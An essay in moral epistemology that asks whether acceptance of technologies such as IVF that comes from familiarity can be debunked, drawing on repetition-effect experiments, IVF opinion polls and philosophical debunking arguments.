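# Debunking moral verdicts that come from habituation

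## What is a habituated verdict, and what would it mean to debunk one?

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) means fertilising a human egg outside the body and then transferring the embryo to a womb. The first child conceived this way, Louise Brown, was born in 1978, and people greeted her as a miracle or a monster, depending on their view of the technique. Today IVF is an ordinary treatment for infertility. People still recognise that it is invasive and psychologically burdensome, but the excitement has gone.

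Other technologies have followed the same path from condemnation through familiarity to acceptance. A habituated verdict is a moral judgment that a person holds largely because of such familiarity. These verdicts raise a problem in moral epistemology, the study of whether and how people can know what is right. If someone stopped objecting to IVF only because she got used to it, she seems to have learned nothing about whether IVF is right. A debunking argument concludes that a belief is unjustified because of what caused it, without offering evidence that the belief is false.

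### Two arguments about getting used to things

In 2007 Tsjalling Swierstra and Arie Rip, two Dutch scholars of technology and ethics, catalogued the moral arguments that recur whenever a new technology arrives. Two of these arguments concern how familiarity affects morals.

Optimists about a new technology use the habituation argument, which grants that the technology offends against present morals but predicts that morals will adapt once people know the technology and its limits. They often cite trains, contraceptives and IVF as precedents. The first trains frightened people and were said to sour the milk of cows that saw them pass. Critics called contraceptives immoral because they would separate sex from procreation, which they did, and many people are now glad of it. Optimists expect the same of technologies in dispute today, such as brain implants that enhance healthy people, and say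 that in ten years nobody will understand the fuss. Swierstra and Rip point out that the argument can also serve as a plan of action, since a promoter who believes it need only wait for the criticism to pass.

Proponents of the moral corruption argument make much the same prediction but see it as the danger. They think people are inclined towards immorality, and that later comfort with a technology only shows how far their morals have declined. In the slippery-slope version, this decline happens over time. Hardly anyone would oppose a chip that lets a paralysed patient communicate, but once the chip exists, firms will market it for less worthy purposes and somebody will use it to manipulate minds. In the spatial version, a sensor that makes sense in a hospital spreads beyond it until all of daily life becomes a medical matter. Proponents of both versions advise stopping now.

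Swierstra and Rip observe that both arguments appear late in a debate, after the ordinary arguments about the technology have failed to settle it. This is plausible, because neither argument gives a reason for or against IVF itself. Even if everyone comes to accept IVF, the optimist has not shown that they are right to accept it. The pessimist assumes from the start that the later verdict is the corrupt one. Both need to explain whether the process that changed people's minds is related to the morality of what they now accept.

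Their example of habituation in official policy is the Dutch Embryo Act. As they describe it, section 24 prohibits creating embryos for scientific research, and section 33(2) requires a reassessment after five years to see whether moral views have evolved. In the English translation, *Act containing rules relating to the use of gametes and embryos* (2019), section 33(2) instead has the ban lapse on a date that a royal decree will fix, requires the proposal for that decree within five years, and does not mention moral views.

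They do come into the explanatory memorandum that the government sent to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, in the session of 2000–2001. In 1998 the government had consulted scientific, patients', women's, pro-life and religious organisations, and had found hardly any support outside scientific circles for creating research embryos. It concluded that public support was still too narrow but would probably widen, because opinion had shifted with each recent advance in the science. The bill therefore already contained the conditions that would apply once the ban was gone. This looks like the habituation argument, but the government expected support to widen through information and discussion, and learning facts and hearing arguments is different from getting used to something. A change of mind that comes about that way is much harder to debunk.

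The forecast was badly off on timing. The five years ran out on 1 September 2007 without a decree, and the ban stayed in force, as the government confirmed in the Eerste Kamer's *Memorie van antwoord* (2008), a written reply to the Senate. The government wanted to delete the deadline and make any lifting of the ban depend on scientific and social insight. It noted that researchers could use embryos left over from IVF and that clinical uses remained remote. A statutory evaluation recommended in 2021 that the ban be lifted, according to Progress Educational Trust's *The Dutch Embryo Act at a crossroads*, and two members of parliament introduced a bill to lift it.

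The Senate approved that bill in November 2026 by 38 votes to 35. The slippery-slope argument is still used. One opponent, Senator Ilse Bezaan, warned against opening the door to "a sliding scale" (Darroch, 2026, *Senators back plan to cultivate embryos for scientific research*). The bill's sponsors had already faced the more specific worry that the change would bring cloning or heritable genetic modification closer. Paternotte and Bevers (2026), in *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag*, replied that the law confines the research to listed medical purposes, that a central committee reviews every proposal, and that the ban on the clinical use of heritable modification remains.

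The vote should not be taken as a sign that the Dutch had become habituated nineteen years late, because the law had kept Dutch laboratories from creating embryos for research since 2002, and so the Dutch had no such practice of their own to get used to. They may have got used to the idea, or to the British practice, which was already legal when the government drafted its memorandum. A margin of three among 73 senators is also a poor measure of public opinion.

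The memorandum's passage on IVF is more telling. The government reasoned that by accepting IVF, society seemed also to have accepted that some embryos perish. Since the treatment had been widely accepted for years, one could instead ask whether there was any reason to put special limits on research with embryos to improve it. The government still found a reason in respect for human life, but it had used the verdict on IVF as a premise in an argument about research embryos. If that verdict rests on familiarity alone, the conclusions people draw from it have the same weakness.

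### Habituation and four other routes to acceptance

Habituation is the weakening of a reaction through repeated exposure, without new reasons or evidence. For example, someone who moves into a house beside a railway stops noticing the trains after a few weeks, without having learned anything new about them.

*Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, 2022) describes an imaginary world that offers a purely moral case of habituation. One year there is no contraceptive pill and people hear calls to be chaste and faithful. The next year the pill is available and people celebrate reproductive autonomy. They simply adjust, much as they would after moving from the country to the city, and the only hard part is breaking old habits. The example is meant to show that a change of habit cannot explain why new technologies sometimes make people unsure which of their values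 apply and set off public disputes about it. This is a problem for the claim that all acceptance of technology is habituated, because where people inquired, their inquiry may partly explain why they accepted the technology.

A woman who disliked IVF in 1978 and accepts it today may have changed her mind because she learned its consequences. Perhaps she feared that the children would be sickly, then watched several grow up much like any others. An observer would find this hard to distinguish from habituation, because in both cases time passes and she sees a good deal of IVF. But unlike someone who had only got used to IVF, she would have stayed opposed if the children had been sickly.

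Or she may have heard an argument. Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink (2025), in *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change*, describe how scholars such as John Robertson defended reproductive autonomy as a moral right in the 1990s disputes over the new techniques. Several countries now protect it in law. The scope of the right is still contested, and the argument for it could be bad. Even so, someone persuaded by that argument holds her verdict for a reason, which her critics have to answer.

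A third possibility is that she acquired a personal stake in the practice. As Hopster and colleagues note, IVF has opened reproduction to people with fertility problems, same-sex couples, single parents and couples who carry genetic diseases. Their relatives may also have a motive to think well of IVF, as a woman with an IVF grandchild does. Such a motive is no better a ground for a moral judgment than familiarity, and it may deserve its own debunking argument. But that argument would be about self-serving bias, and it would not apply to people who had nothing to gain.

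Finally, she may never have accepted IVF. She may have died opposed to it, and pollsters may now be questioning her granddaughter, who never felt the revulsion. Generational replacement of this kind can shift a country from opposing IVF to accepting it without anyone changing her mind, which is one reason why poll totals cannot by themselves reveal habituation. Strictly speaking, habituation did not produce the granddaughter's verdict, because she never had a reaction that could weaken. But her verdict may be no better founded, since she may have absorbed her acceptance as unreflectively as other people lose their objections.

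In real people these influences mix, so the definition of a habituated verdict has to specify what "largely" means. Exposure must be the main basis of the verdict, meaning that the person would not hold it without the exposure. If exposure only made her more comfortable with a conclusion she would have reached anyway, her verdict is not habituated.

Many other influences on moral opinion can accompany exposure. Danaher and Sætra (2023), in *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, list six ways in which technology alters moral beliefs and practices. It can add options, make decisions easier or harder, enable new relationships, change the burdens and expectations within relationships, shift the balance of power in them, or change how people perceive a situation by supplying new information, mental models and metaphors. The list has no separate entry for mere exposure. They do not claim that it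 is complete, so the omission proves little, but anyone who attributes a change of opinion to familiarity must rule out these six other explanations.

They also use "moral change" to mean change in what people take to be good and right, and they leave open whether the moral truth itself ever changes. Any debunker will need this distinction, because debunking presupposes that people can accept a practice and be mistaken about it. If acceptance were enough to make a practice right, getting used to IVF could hardly mislead anyone about whether it is right.

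### Joyce's pill

The philosopher Richard Joyce, who argues that the evolutionary origin of moral beliefs leaves them unjustified, explains the idea with a story about pills. One pill makes people believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo, and another makes them believe that he won. A man who has long believed that Napoleon lost discovers that somebody once slipped him the first pill. Joyce thinks the discovery should shake the man's confidence in his belief, though it does not show that the belief is false.

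The belief is true, since Napoleon did lose. But the man is no longer entitled to it, because the pill would have given him the same belief if the French had won. It would be silly for him to conclude that Napoleon won. He should stop relying on the belief and look the battle up.

Philosophers call this undercutting a belief, as opposed to rebutting it. Rebutting evidence, such as a reliable eyewitness report of a French victory, counts against the belief itself. Undercutting evidence removes the belief's support and leaves open whether it is true. In *Belief pills and the possibility of moral epistemology*, Sinclair similarly separates evolutionary arguments that attack the truth of moral judgments from those that attack their justification. Sinclair objects to the second group that even if one can explain why people make a moral judgment without mentioning its truth, it does not follow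 that the judgment is unjustified. The debunker needs a further step, and Sinclair argues that the evolutionary arguments are ineffective against a range of plausible views about moral truth.

An undercutting argument does not commit the genetic fallacy, the mistake of dismissing a claim because of where it came from. It does not infer "IVF is wrong" from "you got used to IVF", and it does not treat a belief's origin as damaging in itself. Evolution may well have shaped both arithmetic and the moral sense, but Joyce thinks this undermines only moral beliefs, as Adams (2007) explains in *Review of Richard Joyce, The Evolution of Morality*. To explain why mathematical beliefs were useful, we have to assume that they were true. Someone who sees three wolves enter a thicket and two come out, and decides that the thicket is empty, is less likely to survive because one wolf is still inside. Moral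 beliefs, on Joyce's account, helped by strengthening motivation and coordinating groups, which they could do whether or not they were true. Their evolutionary origin therefore undermines them because it lacks a connection to the truth, although theories differ on how to define that connection.

Applied to a person who accepts IVF, the argument has two premises:

1. Causal premise: she accepts IVF mainly because repeated exposure wore down her first reaction to it.
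2. Reliability premise: exposure would have worn down that reaction whether or not IVF was morally acceptable.
3. Therefore, unless she has some other ground for accepting IVF, her acceptance is unjustified.

The second premise describes an off-track process, one that would produce the belief whether or not it was true. The "unless" in the conclusion makes an exception for people who have other grounds for their belief. A man who took the pill but had also read a good history of the battle can keep his belief because the history supports it, and a woman who got used to IVF can keep her verdict if she has reasons for it that don't depend on the familiarity.

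Joyce could stipulate both premises because he invented the pill, but for IVF someone has to establish them. The causal history has to come from psychology, and a woman who was persuaded by Robertson's argument can reject the first premise in her own case. A different reply to the second premise is that perhaps revulsion fades with exposure mainly when there was nothing to be revolted by, and persists when there was. If so, the fading would be some evidence that IVF never warranted revulsion, and getting used to it would be less like swallowing a pill than it first appears.

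## How much of our moral acceptance does familiarity cause?

The causal premise is a claim about one person's history, and we can't test it by rerunning the decades in which she got used to IVF. Psychologists instead test a smaller claim by showing people descriptions of bad behaviour, then having them judge those descriptions alongside new ones. People judge a wrongdoing slightly less harshly when they have seen its description before. This is called the moral repetition effect.

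### Headlines seen before

*Misinformation and Morality* (Effron and Raj, 2019) tests whether people find fake news less unethical to publish when they have seen it before. In the first experiment, 138 Americans saw six false political headlines four times each and rated them on qualities such as how funny or well written they were. After a distracting task, they saw the same six headlines and six new ones, with a notice that fact-checkers had confirmed all twelve were false. They rated how unethical it would be to publish each one on a scale from 0 to 100. New headlines averaged 70.44 and familiar ones 66.37. The experiment randomized which headlines each person saw in advance, so differences between the headlines themselves cannot explain the gap.

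Repetition also makes statements seem truer, but that does not explain the lower condemnation in this experiment, because participants rated the familiar headlines about as accurate as the new ones (1.45 and 1.43 on a four-point scale). In a larger experiment with 796 people, a single earlier viewing lowered condemnation, though only from 77.13 to 75.74.

Effron and Raj then dropped the warning that the headlines were false and asked 296 people how unethical it would be to share them. Ratings fell from 57.43 for new headlines to 52.80 for familiar ones. This time participants also believed the familiar headlines more, liked them more and thought they were more popular. After the researchers statistically controlled for all three, a drop of 2 points remained, less than half the original. Participants also had to choose four headlines to pass on to people in a later study, and on average they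 chose 2.25 familiar ones and 1.75 new ones.

Publishing a false headline is a rather special kind of wrong. In *The Moral Repetition Effect*, Effron (2022) went on to test real and hypothetical business misconduct, everyday misdeeds and violations of basic moral principles. Across seven experiments, 3,301 participants of 55 nationalities rated the behaviour as less unethical and less deserving of punishment if they had already read the same description of it.

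The best independent check is a registered report, in which a journal reviews the study's plan before the researchers know the results. Orchinik, Bhui and Rand (2025), in *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation*, used a newer and larger set of false headlines and again found that repetition reduced condemnation. They also tested whether asking people to rate a headline's accuracy would change the effect, since people who are not thinking about truth may be less outraged by falsehood, but the evidence was insufficient to tell. Their replication makes it unlikely that the effect was specific to Effron and Raj's twelve headlines, but they used only false news, so it is still unclear how far the effect extends to other kinds of wrong.

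### Less anger

The leading explanation is that repetition dulls anger, and people condemn less when they are less angry. Pillai, Fazio and Effron (2023), in *Repeatedly encountered descriptions of wrongdoing seem more true but less unethical*, tested it outside the laboratory. They texted five headlines a day to 607 American adults for 15 days. The headlines included eight invented reports of corporate wrongdoing, such as a flight attendant slapping a crying baby, and each arrived between one and 15 times. On day 16, participants rated how unethical the acts were in these eight headlines and in eight new ones. The new headlines averaged 80.85 and the familiar ones 79.40, a gap about half as large as in laboratory experiments with similar headlines.

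Only three of the 607 participants guessed that the study was about exposure and moral judgment, although another 14 mentioned desensitisation or changes in feeling.

The participants also rated how angry each report made them and how unusual the behaviour seemed. Familiar reports made them 2.08 points less angry, and each point of anger went with 0.47 points of condemnation. Multiplying the two gives a reduction in condemnation of about 1 point, or roughly two thirds of the whole effect. Unusualness accounted for a further quarter of a point, since people found the familiar misdeeds less unusual and judged less unusual ones less harshly. Earlier tests of this second explanation had given mixed results.

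A calculation of this kind cannot establish that the loss of anger caused the leniency. Nobody manipulated the anger, and a person who had come to think a misdeed less serious would probably also report less anger about it. Effron found that the effect disappeared when people were told to judge by reason rather than emotion, which gives the explanation some separate support. But anger can fade through rationalisation as well as habituation, as Pillai and colleagues mention. People who rationalise talk themselves into thinking that what they keep hearing about is not so bad. Unlike habituation, this requires them to form a thought about the misdeed, even if a poor one.

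Repetition can also make moral judgments harsher. A reader who keeps seeing the same story from different people may infer that it is notorious, and so presumably serious. In *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation*, Brady and Effron (2025) compared the effect of this inference with that of dulled feeling. They ran five experiments with 3,939 people, who read about corporate wrongdoings from three different news outlets or individuals. Repetition lowered condemnation in three of the experiments. In another, the researchers drew attention to more than a million negative reactions to each familiar story. Repetition still dulled people's feelings, but it no longer made their judgments more lenient.

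This makes it harder to draw conclusions about technologies from headlines. People encounter IVF in a newspaper, a sermon or a neighbour's family rather than as the same sentence over and over, and they learn something from each encounter about what other people think. After ten years of exposure, their views could be quite different depending on whether the people around them protested against IVF or celebrated it.

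### How large is the effect?

The online supplement to *Affective And Cognitive Underpinnings of Moral Condemnation* describes two of these experiments in detail, both with British participants. In one, each report of a wrongdoing came from a different news outlet, and in the other, each came from a different social media user. The table shows their results alongside the earlier ones. Higher ratings mean that participants judged the wrongdoing more unethical.

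| Experiment | People | Earlier viewings | New | Familiar | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effron and Raj, with a warning | 138 | 4 | 70.44 | 66.37 | 4.07 |
| Effron and Raj, with a warning | 796 | 1 | 77.13 | 75.74 | 1.39 |
| Effron and Raj, without a warning | 296 | 4 | 57.43 | 52.80 | 4.63 |
| Pillai and colleagues, by text message | 607 | 1 to 15 | 80.85 | 79.40 | 1.45 |
| Brady and Effron's supplement, news outlets | 1,003 | 2 | 70.52 | 68.65 | 1.87 |
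| Brady and Effron's supplement, social media | 807 | 2 | 75.67 | 72.58 | 3.09 |

Among the 1,003 people who read reports from different news outlets, ratings fell by 1.87 points out of 100. Some people were harsher than others across all the headlines, and these differences had a standard deviation of about 15 points, eight times the size of the effect. If every rating above some point on the scale counted as a condemnation, and the ratings of a given headline roughly followed a bell curve, a shift of 1.87 points would move at most about 3 in 100 of them across that point. Exposure would be the main basis of the verdict for those few people, and everyone else would have reached the same verdict without it.

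Pillai and colleagues found that more viewings brought more leniency, but each additional viewing had less effect. Condemnation fell by 0.80 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the number of viewings, or about 0.55 points for each doubling. By that formula, a headline seen sixteen times rates 2.2 points lower than one seen once. Small effects may add up over years of living with a technology, which involve far more exposure than two weeks of text messages. But by the same formula, a thousand viewings would lower the rating by 5.5 points and a million would lower it by 11, to about 70.

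The formula is unreliable that far beyond the data, and it may be a poor guide to what happens over decades. Still, it doesn't support the idea that people will eventually approve of what they once condemned if enough time passes. Pillai and colleagues write that repetition is "unlikely to make wrongdoings seem right".

A defender of the causal premise can reply that slapping a baby is a poor comparison for IVF. People have solid reasons to condemn the slap, and those reasons remain after the anger fades. An objection to a new technology that is little more than an initial shudder may disappear when the shudder does. This seems plausible, but the experiments support it only weakly. When Effron and Raj left out the warning, people began near the middle of the scale, where judgments are presumably less settled, and the drop was the largest in the table. But more than half of that drop was associated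 with changes in belief, liking and apparent popularity.

### Approving of what exists

People may also come to approve of a practice without any repetition. The psychologists Scott Eidelman and Christian Crandall found that people treat the mere existence of something as evidence that it is good, which they call existence bias. In a study they ran with colleagues, Americans were more willing to support torture in interrogations when a single description presented it as a long-standing practice rather than a new one. The participants who judged familiar misdeeds to be less unusual, and therefore less bad, may have similarly inferred that what is common is acceptable.

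Existence bias could explain why the granddaughter who never felt any revulsion at IVF approves of it, and it could take effect within a day. It is also a doubtful source of moral acceptance, but a debunker who relies on it needs a different causal premise than one who relies on habituation.

### IVF in the polls

Public opinion on IVF appears to be the best evidence that familiarity causes moral acceptance. In a 1969 Harris poll, a majority of Americans thought producing test-tube babies was "against God's will", according to Reason's *Americans Afraid of Genome-Editing to Cure Sick Kids*. Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* reports that in May 2024, 82% called IVF morally acceptable and 10% morally wrong. An article in The Conversation interprets the change as habituation, with acceptance growing as Americans got used to the idea of doctors manipulating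 embryos.

Most Americans supported IVF too early for familiarity with the treatment to explain their support. Gallup interviewed 2,684 American adults between 4 and 7 August 1978, when Louise Brown, the only baby yet born through IVF, was less than two weeks old. Kiefer (2003), in *Gallup Brain*, reports that 60% favoured IVF, 28% opposed it, and 53% would use it themselves if they could not otherwise have a child. Although 93% knew Brown's story, and some may have been reading about test-tube babies for years, they had had no time to get used to IVF as a medical treatment. They had, however, just received evidence that it could produce a living child. Existence bias could also have increased support, since IVF had just become something that existed.

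It is not even clear how hostile the public had been before. The Congressional Research Service's *Genetic Engineering* (1972), which included IVF in that category, reported that the most vocal critics were biomedical researchers, ethicists and philosophers, and that the general public had not yet reacted in a concerted way. Someone can also believe that test-tube babies are against God's will in general and still side with a childless couple. Gallup's 1978 question made this easy by asking people whether they opposed IVF as "not natural" or favoured it because it would let couples have children they could not otherwise have.

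Differences in wording make most comparisons over time unreliable. The article in The Conversation compares the 28% who opposed IVF in 1978 with the 12% who called it morally wrong in a 2013 Pew poll, and describes the change as a significant decrease. But 46% in the Pew poll said that using IVF was not a moral issue, an answer that Gallup's 1978 question did not invite. Wording can make a large difference even within a year. In May 2024, Gallup found that 82% considered IVF morally acceptable, while *Most support protecting access to IVF* (AP-NORC, 2024) later found that 62% favoured protecting access to it. The 20-point gap reflects the different questions rather than a change in opinion. Gallup had not included IVF in its annual survey of moral values before 2024, so its 82% has no exact predecessor.

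Australia has much better survey data. Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues (2003), in *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*, collected fourteen surveys that each asked about 1,000 people whether they approved of IVF for infertile married couples. Approval rose from 77% in July 1981 to 86% in November 2001. The increase is real, but most Australians approved from the start, which leaves only a nine-point rise that familiarity might explain. Approval also fell by eight points in the first year. Kovacs and colleagues tentatively connect this fall with bad publicity about matters such as discarding spare embryos, and if they are right, approval fell while Australians were hearing more about IVF.

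### Several causes, one curve

Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the later rise may have come from frequent discussion in the media and from the growing number of IVF births, which by then made up nearly 2% of births in Australia. Both can make people used to IVF, but people can also learn from them.

The most obvious thing for people to learn about IVF was whether it was safe. In a review printed in the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), the ethicist LeRoy Walters ranked twelve issues by how often they came up in the ethical literature on clinical IVF research. Risk to the future child came first, and whether the method was natural or artificial came ninth. Members of the public may have had other priorities, but twenty years of healthy children could reassure anyone who shared the ethicists' main worry.

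Walters also expected IVF itself to change. More successful implantation, and freezing eggs instead of fertilising them all, might partly address the objection to losing embryos. People who approved of IVF in 2001 may have been approving of something slightly different from what people had rejected earlier.

Generational replacement alone could also have produced the Australian rise. Suppose that in 1981 the oldest third of Australians approved of IVF at a rate of 60%, and everyone else at 85.5%. Overall approval is then 77%. Over the next twenty years the oldest third die and an equal number of young people take their place, of whom 87% approve. Overall approval is now 86%, as in the real surveys, although no survivor has changed her mind. These rates are invented, but Kovacs and colleagues report approval for whole samples without breaking it down by age, so their figures cannot rule out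 a similar pattern. Replacement matters more over the longer American record, because anyone old enough for Gallup to interview in August 1978 was at least 63 by May 2024.

Some changes in moral opinion also have little to do with the technology. Between 1993 and 2000, Australian approval of letting single women use donor sperm rose from 18% to 38%, and for lesbian women it rose from 7% to 31%. Seven years is too short for generational replacement to explain much of this. The medical procedure was the same for both groups, and presumably the public's view of the women had changed. Gallup reports that Americans have become more liberal on many moral issues over the past quarter of a century, with some levelling off recently. Approval of IVF could have risen as part of that trend even if nobody had become more familiar with IVF.

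Other details in the Australian surveys also make it harder to credit exposure. Approval of donating spare embryos to other couples rose from 45% in 1982 to 65% in 1993, but disapproval stayed at 30% throughout. The gain matches a fall in the undecided, from 25% to 5%. Habituation should soften opponents, yet their share did not shrink. Some opponents may have changed their minds while others replaced them, since these totals show only the net change.

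Australian opinion on surrogacy, where another woman carries a couple's child, moved in two directions. In 1982, when the question did not mention payment, 32% approved and 44% disapproved. In 1993, 53% approved of altruistic surrogacy, but only 30% approved of commercial surrogacy and 59% disapproved of it. Eleven years of hearing about the practice evidently did not make Australians comfortable with every form of it. The comparison is limited, because people in 1982 might have drawn the same distinction if the pollsters had offered it.

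Familiarity also doesn't guarantee that acceptance will last. Optimists often cite contraceptives as a precedent, and Americans have lived with the pill for more than sixty years. Yet Zeale (2026) reports that in Gallup's latest survey, the proportion who find birth control morally acceptable fell in one year from 90% to 83%, the lowest figure since Gallup first asked in 2012. Acceptance of gambling, having children outside marriage and cloning animals fell too, so the cause probably has little to do with contraception. Part of the fall may also be chance, since the survey had about 1,000 respondents.

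To isolate familiarity, researchers would need to find people who condemn an unfamiliar technology and repeatedly expose a random half of them to it, without telling them anything new about its safety, benefits or popularity. They would then need to follow both halves long enough to see whether the people with more exposure came to accept it. This would be difficult because almost any realistic encounter with a technology carries some information. No study appears to have shown a technology moving from condemned to accepted through exposure alone. In the experiments that isolate exposure, judgments shift by only a few points, and the polls that record larger changes don't show whether exposure caused them. Someone who says that the public accepts IVF because it got used to it may be right about some people, but so far this is a conjecture about how they came to accept it.

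## When does the origin of a moral belief count against it?

Suppose the conjecture is true of one woman, and she accepts IVF only because she got used to it. That gives a debunker the causal premise, but every belief has a cause, including those we are right to hold. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the child's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good ground for it. A debunker therefore has to explain why familiarity is a worse kind of cause than a memory. Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem in debates about evolution.

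### The evolutionary arguments

Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) begins with the claim that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. A creature that treated danger to its life as a reason to go ahead would soon die, and one that attacked its own young would leave few descendants. People in most cultures judge that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. These are the judgments one would expect selection to favour. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might feel that they ought to kill other men's infants, and women might not blame them for it.

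Street argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or right independently of anyone's attitudes. A realist has to explain how natural selection relates to these independent truths. If there is no relation, trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, where we might arrive, but only by luck. If there is a relation, presumably our ancestors survived partly because they could recognise moral truths. That is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks a simpler one is better. Creatures that valued their offspring's lives left more descendants, and biologists can explain this without assuming that the creatures recognised a truth.

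A realist may answer that people can reflect on their values and correct for evolution's influence. Street replies that reflection always means testing some value judgments against others. If evolution has distorted nearly all of them, the judgments people use to make corrections are likely to be distorted too. The woman who got used to IVF is in a better position. She can check her view of the treatment against her belief that it is wrong to make children suffer, which did not come from getting used to IVF.

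Street adds that a critic of realism could build the same dilemma around any influence on our values, evolutionary or not. The influence would have to be so extensive that treating it as a distortion led to scepticism, and science would have to explain it better than the realist can. Familiarity's influence does not seem extensive enough, since it shifts judgments by a few points out of 100 in the experiments that isolate it. A realist can therefore concede that familiarity distorts some verdicts and still trust the others. Habituation seems to pose little threat to realism, though it may be a problem for this woman's acceptance of IVF.

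Joyce's evolutionary argument rests on a general principle, which Egeland (2022) quotes in *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation*. The principle is that if we discover a complete and well-supported explanation of why someone holds a belief, and it nowhere presupposes that the belief is true, this discovery must affect whether the belief is justified. Joyce thinks evolution supplies such an explanation for moral beliefs. Street takes this kind of result as a reason to reject realism, whereas Joyce thinks that moral claims are about objective facts and concludes that nobody is justified in believing them. Kahane (2011) explains in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* that people may still have practical reasons to keep them as useful fictions.

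### What the two premises have to establish

Kahane notes that people use arguments of this form in ordinary life. A doting mother admires whatever her son does, and would admire him just as much if he did the opposite. Anyone who remarks on this supplies a causal premise, that affection explains her belief, and what Kahane calls an epistemic premise, that affection does not track the truth. The epistemic premise is the same as the reliability premise. On some views, the mother's belief is justified as long as she is unaware of the influence, but Kahane argues that on any plausible view she cannot justifiably keep it once somebody has pointed the influence out.

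The causal premise must show more than that an off-track influence contributed to a belief. For Kahane, such an influence debunks the belief only if it leaves no room for influences that do track the truth. Kahane discusses a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. The disease may only have drawn Marx's attention to something he had independent reason to believe. Similarly, Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that does not discredit relativity. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* makes the related point that if people reached some of their moral beliefs partly by recognising good reasons, a list of psychological and social causes does not fully explain those beliefs.

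Suppose a woman found IVF so repellent in 1978 that she would not listen to any defence of it, but after ten years of familiarity she was calm enough to read Robertson on reproductive autonomy. If his argument is what convinces her now, familiarity only made her willing to read it. But she may have looked for arguments because she was already comfortable with IVF, and might have accepted any she found. Kahane would call that rationalisation, and it would not protect her belief from debunking. An observer would struggle to tell which had happened, and she might too.

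On the philosopher Shaun Nichols's view, as Egeland sets it out, a belief is irrational if it rests on an epistemically defective psychological process, such as wishful thinking, guesswork or hasty generalisation. These are bad ways to form beliefs about anything, so a debunker can criticise them without first settling what moral facts are like. Habituation may belong on the list. A factory worker who no longer notices the noise has learned nothing about whether it is damaging his hearing, so he would be foolish to infer from his comfort that it is safe. A woman who infers from her comfort with IVF that it is acceptable seems to make the same mistake.

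Egeland objects that calling a way of forming beliefs "defective" does not explain what is wrong with it. Wishful thinking might be defective because it usually leads to false beliefs, or because a wish is not evidence. Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what makes a belief's origin count against it, and not all lead to the same conclusion about IVF.

### Four accounts of the fault

The reliability premise, as worded so far, expresses one of these accounts: the woman would accept IVF even if it were wrong. Philosophers call such a belief insensitive. To apply the test, we have to imagine that IVF is wrong. One way is to imagine that the children were sickly and ask whether exposure would still have worn down her objection. If her acceptance is purely habituated, it would have. Another way is to keep every fact about IVF the same and imagine that only its morality is different.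 Many philosophers think this is impossible, because they think the basic moral principles could not have been different. Even if it is possible, too many people fail this version of the test. Someone whom Robertson persuaded would have read the same pages and found them just as persuasive even if IVF were wrong.

Insensitivity is not always a fault, either. Egeland quotes an example from White about a jury with fingerprints, eyewitness reports and a DNA match. The jurors are justified in believing that the defendant is guilty, and so in believing that nobody framed him by planting all the evidence. But if somebody had framed him that way, the jurors would have seen the same evidence and still believed that nobody had.

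A second proposal is that the origin of the woman's belief counts against it because she could easily have been wrong. Korman and Locke, in *Against Minimalist Responses to Moral Debunking Arguments*, call a belief safe if the person could not easily have been mistaken. Suppose IVF is permissible, but the woman might easily have grown up in a country that banned it, where she would have kept her objection. She is then right by luck, and her belief is unsafe. Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, similarly argues that evolutionary explanations undermine moral beliefs by showing that those beliefs reflect accidents of ancestry. Whales, for example, have horizontal tails because they descend from land mammals that ran by flexing their spines up and down, though a vertical tail would have served them as well.

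Now suppose that IVF was bound to spread and that nearly everyone was bound to get used to it. The woman would then have accepted it in any situation that could easily have come about. If IVF is permissible, and could not easily have been impermissible, her belief is safe. This result is odd, because the harder the process that produced her belief was to resist, the safer the belief is. Similarly, suppose a man swallows a pill that makes him believe that 17 times 19 is 323. He could not easily have been wrong, provided that he was unlikely to have taken a different pill, because the answer could not have been anything else. But he should still check the multiplication when he finds out about the pill.

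Korman and Locke think that both tests check for the wrong thing. They imagine someone who uses a magic 8-ball, a fortune-telling toy, to find out who has a crush on her. They hold that once she realises it is only a toy, she should give up the beliefs it gave her, simply because the facts about who likes her neither explain those beliefs nor result from them. She does not first have to work out how easily she could have been wrong. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, gives the similar case of a reader who believes a book about events on a distant planet and then learns that its author made them up. This account also covers the pill case, because arithmetic had nothing to do with what the man swallowed. It counts against a purely habituated acceptance of IVF too, at least for a realist, because exposure explains that acceptance without any reference to whether IVF is permissible.

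Egeland reports two objections that Nichols raised against Joyce's version of this idea. In the first, a commuter believes that she will be at work tomorrow. Her intentions completely explain the belief, and the explanation does not presuppose that she will arrive, since the trains may be on strike, but she is still justified. The second concerns the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, who believed that heat was a substance called caloric. No good explanation of his belief can presuppose its truth, because it is false, but he had good evidence for it. Korman and Locke's version is looser than Joyce's and accounts better for the commuter's belief. It requires, roughly, a connection to the sort of facts that the belief is about, and her earlier journeys to work are facts of that sort. Lavoisier's belief is harder to account for, because there was never any caloric for it to be connected to.

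Another approach treats a belief's history as ordinary evidence that the person has made a mistake. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that people of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a certain distinction in the philosophy of language, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen was disturbed to think that he might accept the distinction because he had chosen Oxford. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) argues that influences of this kind, which affect a belief without bearing on its truth, are everywhere and often harmless, but that they matter when they are evidence of error. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine has such evidence, even though the hypnosis has no bearing on which city is the capital.

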